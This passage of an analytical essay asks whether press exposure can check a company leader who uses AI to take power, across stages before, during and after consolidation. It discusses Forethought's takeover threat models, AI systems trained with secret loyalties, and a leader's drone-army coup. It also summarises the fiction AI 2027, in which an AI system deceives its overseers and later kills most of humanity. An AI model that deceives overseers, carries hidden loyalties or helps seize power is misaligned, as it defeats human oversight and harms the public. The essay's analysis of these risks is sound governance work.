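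Sudden moves also leave records. A chief executive who gave himself sole access to a model would have to change permissions that other people use, and diverting a large amount of computing power would delay someone else's project. AI agents produce far more detailed logs than people do. Huang deleted messages from his phone, but an order carried out by thousands of agents could leave traces in many systems at once. The company holds those records and could destroy them, though destroying evidence after a subpoena is a crime, and prosecutors can often prove it more easily than the original offence.

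An AI workforce might be harder to corrupt than a human one. Forethought wants companies to train their systems to refuse orders to insert secret loyalties, and to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. A system that followed these rules reliably would report a leader whom employees might protect out of fear. But the leader's company writes the rules, and AI systems often cannot tell an illegitimate request from a legitimate one, such as a request to help research ways of detecting secret loyalties.

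Forethought gives two reasons why such protections could matter even though a powerful leader might remove them. First, other people would notice the removal and could resist, especially if a government contract required the protections. Second, many leaders who would take power if given an easy opportunity might never set out to dismantle the safeguards preventing it. The second reason is a guess about character and gives little reassurance about a leader already determined to take power.

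Present evidence shows that AI is taking over some of the work that potential witnesses do and can out-argue expert humans in text, but not that frontier models have made exposure useless. The claims about undetectable loyalties and governments that no longer need their citizens are much more speculative. The leader's most worrying advantage is that he gets the newest models first and can decide how long everyone else waits.

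### Before, during and after control by AI

The value of exposure depends on when it comes. It helps to distinguish three stages, although a real company might move through them unevenly.

**Before consolidation**, a leader may control the votes but still needs engineers, customers, suppliers and a tolerant government. The frontier AI companies appear to be at this stage in late 2026. Press exposure can embarrass leaders into changing a policy, persuade valuable staff to threaten to leave, and give prosecutors a reason to open a case. It can also lead the board to fire the chief executive, if the board has the power and the will.

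At this stage, exposure could do the most lasting good by helping to establish protections that would be hard to remove later, such as outside evaluators who can examine models and publish their findings, legal protection for employees who talk, and a rule that no executive has sole access to a company's best models. But there may be little to expose yet. A leader who has only asked a few engineers about special access has an innocent explanation, and a reporter who calls it the start of a coup will sound alarmist.

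**During consolidation**, AI does most of the important work, but the leader still depends on a few people and companies. These might include the engineers who maintain the security systems, directors who have chosen not to ask questions, and suppliers of chips and electricity. He also needs the government not to intervene. The evidence would be much stronger by then, but fewer people would have it. A news story could persuade one of the remaining engineers to refuse to cooperate, or warn officials that they were about to lose control over the company. Even if the leader kept his job, a delay would help by giving rivals and governments time to catch up with his models.

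*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, includes a leak at about this point. In October 2027 the New York Times reports on a leaked memo from OpenBrain, an invented company, warning that its newest AI system, Agent-4, may be deceiving the people in charge of it. The public is alarmed, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

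The scenario then splits into two endings, depending on whether the committee decides to keep using Agent-4. If it does, AI systems eventually kill almost all of humanity. If it stops and develops safer systems, humanity survives, with a small group holding extraordinary power.

The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that a leak would have these effects, but it does show what a group of forecasters found plausible. In the story, exposure changes who takes part in decisions within weeks, but it does not determine what those people do, and the chief executive ends up still in the job, much as Altman did. The leak concerns a dangerous AI system rather than a leader's plan to take power, so OpenBrain's chief executive can accept oversight without admitting to a crime. Even in the better ending, very few people hold power. The leak has an effect only because people who know about Agent-4 still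 work at the company and the White House can still impose a committee.

Institutions may be too slow for this stage. Jacob Zuma left office eight months after the Gupta leaks, and Nixon resigned 26 months after the burglary. The share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. Nobody knows whether it will keep rising at that pace, and leading a task under supervision is very different from running a company. But an investigation that is fairly quick by political standards could begin while a leader still needs his staff and finish when he no longer does.

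**After control by AI is complete**, the leader no longer needs the people who could once have refused. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a company has replaced all its employees and built factories run by robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones and uses them to seize power. An accurate news story the next day would tell people what had happened but give them no way to reverse it.

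Exposure might still have some use. A foreign government or a rival company with comparable AI could act on it, and people who knew the truth could try to leave the country or protect others. A record of what the leader did would matter if his control ever failed. He might also care about his reputation, though relying on that would be foolish. No ruler has ever had complete control, and one who still needed power stations or foreign chips would remain open to some pressure.

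Outsiders may not be able to tell when a company passes from one stage to the next. Its leaders could hide how capable their models were and keep employing thousands of people whose work the company no longer needed. A newspaper that waited for conclusive proof might therefore publish too late to make a difference, but publishing too early could give the leaders a chance to discredit the warning.
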